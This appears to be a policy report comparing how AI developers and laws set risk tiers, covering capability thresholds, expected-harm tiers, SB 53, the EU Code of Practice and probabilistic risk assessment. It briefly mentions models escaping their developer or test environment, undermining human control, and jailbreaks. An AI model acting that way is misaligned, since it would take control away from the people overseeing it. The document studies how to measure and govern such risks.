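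OpenAI does not appear to have released a new version by 18 November, when its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the company's current practice. OpenAI now believes that frontier models should train without live internet access, and it has its strongest models try to break out of the isolated systems. It has held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2007, the National Research Council recommended much the same approach for critical software.

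These changes go well beyond the 2025 document, and some directly address the failures at Hugging Face. But OpenAI says only that its advisory group "may" review the resulting decisions. Outsiders know that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but because it has not published a Critical standard, they cannot tell what the model would have to do to pass.

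## Laws and proposals that define AI tiers by expected harm

OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's weapons thresholds are defined by what a model can do. Some researchers would rather define AI tiers by expected harm, which is the likelihood of an event multiplied by its severity. For example, a 1 percent chance of an attack that would kill 1,000 people has an expected harm of ten deaths. Aviation provides a precedent, since it limits the probability of each class of failure. The European and Californian laws refer to both capabilities and harm, but neither sets a probability.

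### The case for each kind of threshold

A developer can test a model's capability before releasing it. For example, specialists can ask the model for help with a chemical weapon and judge whether its answers would be useful to someone without training. They don't need to know how many people want such a weapon, and another laboratory can repeat the test. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) argues for tiers based on expected harm, but accepts that capability tests are fairly simple and avoid the uncertainty of estimating likelihood and severity.

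The argument for expected harm is that people object to the danger a capability creates, not to the capability itself. Many university chemists could make a poison gas, and the public tolerates this because hardly any of them try. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Figures like these are easier to dispute than a company's judgement that its model gives novices no "meaningful" help.

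Expected harm can also rise while the model stays the same. Caputo and colleagues note that a skilled new terrorist group or a newly discovered jailbreak could move a released model into a higher tier. Repeating the original capability test would not detect either change. Developers know little about terrorist groups, and the memo suggests that governments should supply that part of the estimate. This division of knowledge between developers and governments is a serious practical obstacle to tiers of this kind.

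### What the laws measure

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For the most capable general-purpose models, however, it relies on the amount of computation used in training, which is much easier to measure. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk, though the developer can try to rebut this presumption.

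Training compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for harm. It is useful because developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute, and models that reason at length before answering can do more than one would predict from their training compute alone.

Developers of these models can show that they comply with the Act by signing its Code of Practice (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The Code, published in July 2025, requires measurable tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must define the tiers by capabilities and may add estimates of risk. Ziosi and colleagues note that these estimates can take many forms, from a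 single word such as "moderate" to a range of probabilities paired with a range of damage in euros. Signatories must also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss capabilities, models can improve after testing, and users can get around safeguards.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes closer to defining risk by expected harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

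| | Models covered | Severity | Likelihood | Basis for tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations | No figure | No figure | Training compute |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories' models with systemic risk | Estimate optional | Estimate optional | Capabilities |
| SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and material" | Developer's own capability thresholds |

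SB 53 sets a numerical threshold for severity but not for likelihood, so a "material" risk could be one in ten or one in ten thousand. The severity threshold also applies to each incident separately, so a hundred attacks that each killed ten people would cause 1,000 deaths without any of them counting as a catastrophe.

California requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law therefore defines the harm but lets each company choose which capabilities signal it. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to write vague frameworks, which are harder to violate.

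### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind fit the laws

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 to comply with laws like these, covers harmful manipulation, although the company had dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework a year earlier. The law seems to be why OpenAI covers this hazard again. Signatories of the Code, including OpenAI, must cover manipulation because it is one of the four risks that need tiers.

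The Code also requires at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Astra is already at the top cybersecurity level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so the framework's levels alone would not meet this requirement for Astra. The requirement is good because it makes a company describe the next danger before building a model that poses it.

An attack that killed 200 people would be a catastrophe under California law but would not meet OpenAI's definition of "severe harm", which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

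Google DeepMind's tiers, called critical capability levels, cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and the acceleration of AI research. The company also has experimental levels for "instrumental reasoning", which could help a model undermine human control. Each of the other risks has a single grade of danger, whereas OpenAI separates High from Critical.

According to Stelling and colleagues, Google DeepMind associates its levels with a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defines none of those terms. It explicitly sets no limit on acceptable risk for the experimental levels. But it explains its security recommendations better than most companies do. For example, it recommends much stronger protection for a model that can accelerate AI research, because a thief could use that model to develop still more powerful ones. This explanation links a capability to a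 consequence, which is part of what advocates of defining tiers by expected harm want, but it doesn't include a probability.

### The Oxford memo

*Risk Tiers* came out of a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society, convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. The memo, published in June 2025, recommends numerical tiers wherever someone can estimate likelihood and severity, and tiers based on scenarios where nobody can. It recommends tiers based on capabilities only for risks that suit neither method.

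To illustrate numerical tiers, Caputo and colleagues suggest that a society might accept an 85 percent chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1 percent chance of a serious one, but refuse chances of 95 and 5 percent respectively. They think cybersecurity is a good place to start. Records of past attacks provide a baseline, and organisations already report many new ones. AI systems will also probably break into weak systems before strong ones, so small losses should give warning of larger ones. But that warning may be short. OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in cybersecurity in about seven months, which left little time to collect evidence from real attacks.

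According to the memo, the severity of a loss of control is especially hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much. In a scenario-based scheme, the top tier is a harmful scenario that happens in full, and the lower tiers are partial versions of it. For example, the top tier might be a model that escapes its developer permanently, and a lower tier might be a model that leaves its test environment before staff shut it down. This gives regulators something concrete to look for, but they may have to wait for a partial disaster before they can use the lower tiers. Some catastrophes, such as the release of an engineered virus, might happen without a smaller version first.

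Caputo and colleagues also recommend safety buffers, so that a borderline system goes into the higher tier. The buffer should grow with the measurement error and with the severity of the tier. This is precautionary assignment with a stated margin, which makes it more predictable than a company announcing that it "cannot rule out" a level.

Numerical tiers could give developers more freedom in choosing safeguards. If a company knew how much each safeguard reduced expected harm, it could choose the cheapest combination that brought a model into an acceptable tier. A regulator could instead require particular safeguards regardless of cost, which the memo suggests may be better while so little is known about how well they work. In either case, the memo calls for governments and the public to decide how much risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in American aviation the regulator,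 not the manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

### Twelve frameworks and no stated probability

Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They first published the results in December 2025, and the median score in their revised paper is 18 percent.

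| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft, Amazon | 18% each |
| xAI, NVIDIA | 16% each |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

None of the 12 companies states how much risk it will accept as a combination of severity and probability. The highest score on this criterion was 10 percent. OpenAI and Magic received it for partly numerical definitions of severe harm, and Meta for hoping that others would help quantify risks. xAI gives figures for the severity of misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but no acceptable probability. No company sets a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent.

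A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score 54 percent overall. It would score only 39 percent for analysing and evaluating risk, the part that includes stated tolerances. The missing probabilities are therefore an industry-wide gap that companies cannot close by copying one another.

The scores measure what companies have written down, so a company that manages risk well but publishes little scores badly, and one that breaks detailed promises can score well. Meta finishes just ahead of Google DeepMind largely because Meta's wording is more definite. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which it ranked third. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has since replaced the version that SaferAI scored.

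The benchmark assumes that companies should state a tolerance for risk. Stelling and colleagues took it from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote their paper. He and two of the paper's other co-authors contributed to the Oxford memo, so the paper and the memo are not independent support for numerical tiers. The finding that no company states an acceptable probability is more reliable than the percentages, since anyone can check it by reading the frameworks.

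### Baselines that move

Some developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that the baselines differ widely and may be human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model or a competitor's model. They warn that if the baseline keeps moving, the total risk can grow without anyone noticing, a problem they call the "boiling frog".

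Suppose each new model is 10 percent riskier than the last, and its developer considers each increase acceptable. After eight such increases, the risk is 1.1⁸, or about 2.1 times the original level. Competition can have the same effect if each company uses its rivals as the baseline. For example, OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without them. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a similar option.

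A fixed baseline avoids this. OpenAI's "net new" criterion uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. The EU's compute threshold is also fixed unless the European Commission changes it, but the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which keep improving.

Another advantage of expected harm is that it can be added up across companies, whereas ratings such as High cannot. If ten companies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 1 percent. Caputo and colleagues stress that society bears the combined risk from all companies, while most discussion is about one company at a time.

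### One capability in two deployments

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance of damage to a reactor core, by tracing sequences of failures and combining their probabilities. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose a version for AI. Assessors break a scenario into steps and estimate the probability of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened. In a simple case,

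P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Test results can inform individual steps. If testers get past a safety filter in 30 percent of attempts, for example, assessors can use that figure as partial evidence for the chance of misuse. They then assign the scenario one of nine likelihood levels, most of them ten times as likely as the level below, and one of six severity levels. A table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9.

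This invented example uses their table. A model can guide an untrained person through making a toxic agent, and a successful attack would kill 1,000 people. There would be about one serious attempt every 50 years if the developer offered the model only to vetted laboratories, and four a year if it released the model to the public. In both cases, the model gives the same help and 1 percent of attempts succeed.

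| | Vetted laboratories | Public release |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 0.02 | 4 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of a successful attack in a year | 1 in 5,000 | About 1 in 25 |
| Deaths in a successful attack | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.2 | 40 |
| Risk level (0–9) | 4 | 6 |

A capability threshold would put the model in the same tier in both deployments, even though public release has 200 times the expected deaths. In practice, a company with capability tiers would also consider the deployment when choosing safeguards.

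The 1 percent success rate is the least well-supported number in the example, because few people have attempted such an attack and a realistic trial would be unethical. Suppose the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10 percent, a hundredfold range.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Vetted laboratories | Public release |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Level 3 (0.02 expected deaths a year) | Level 5 (4) |
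| 1% | Level 4 (0.2) | Level 6 (40) |
| 10% | Level 5 (2) | Level 7 (400) |

Because this one factor is uncertain, each deployment could fall at any of three levels, and the two ranges overlap at Level 5. If a regulator prohibited anything at Level 6 or above, nobody could say with confidence whether public release was allowed.

The same amount of uncertainty about deaths would have less effect, because the severity levels are much wider than the likelihood levels. One severity level runs from 700 to 40,000 deaths. If 1 percent of attempts succeed and an attack could kill anywhere from 100 to 10,000 people, public release is at Level 5 or 6, although expected deaths again range from 4 to 400.

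The wide levels can also rank risks in the wrong order, as other risk matrices do. A 1 in 5 chance of 1,000 deaths is Level 7, while a 1 in 5,000 chance of 4 million deaths is only Level 6, even though its expected deaths are four times higher (800 rather than 200).

### The charge of false precision

Critics of such estimates can object that the figure of 40 deaths a year is the product of three guesses but looks like a measurement, and that an official may remember it without the hundredfold range around it. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare very different risks. Some harms, such as damage to fundamental rights, may not fit a numerical scale.

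Wisakanto and colleagues accept that their estimates will be imprecise and that different assessors may not reproduce them. To address this, they use broad bands instead of exact probabilities and require assessors to record the evidence and assumptions behind each step. A critic can then challenge a particular step, such as the figure of four attempts a year, which is more productive than arguing over whether a disaster is "plausible".

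The invented example supports part of this reply. The success rate is uncertain but the same in both deployments, so public release has 200 times the expected deaths whichever value is correct. A developer could confidently conclude that vetting users greatly reduces the danger. The numbers are much less useful for deciding whether either deployment is safe enough, because that depends on the actual success rate.

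Broad bands don't fully solve the problem either. When assessors still disagree after discussing their reasons, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend using the highest well-justified estimate. This is sensible for a single scenario, but if assessors also raised each of three factors tenfold to be careful, the product would be 1,000 times their best estimate, and they might restrict a fairly safe model.

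However, a company that releases a model after a capability test has accepted some chance of disaster, even if it never puts a number on that chance. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that a company without a stated tolerance sets one implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, and that this implicit tolerance is hard for outsiders to examine. A rough figure with its assumptions attached is easier to criticise than no figure.

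The reply therefore works only if readers see the assumptions. Wisakanto and colleagues' tool prints the highest risk level on a report card and keeps the detailed reasoning in a separate log, which they say people should read alongside the card. In the example, a regulator who received only the card might see "Level 7" and not know that the best estimate was Level 6, or that the difference came from a success rate that nobody had measured.
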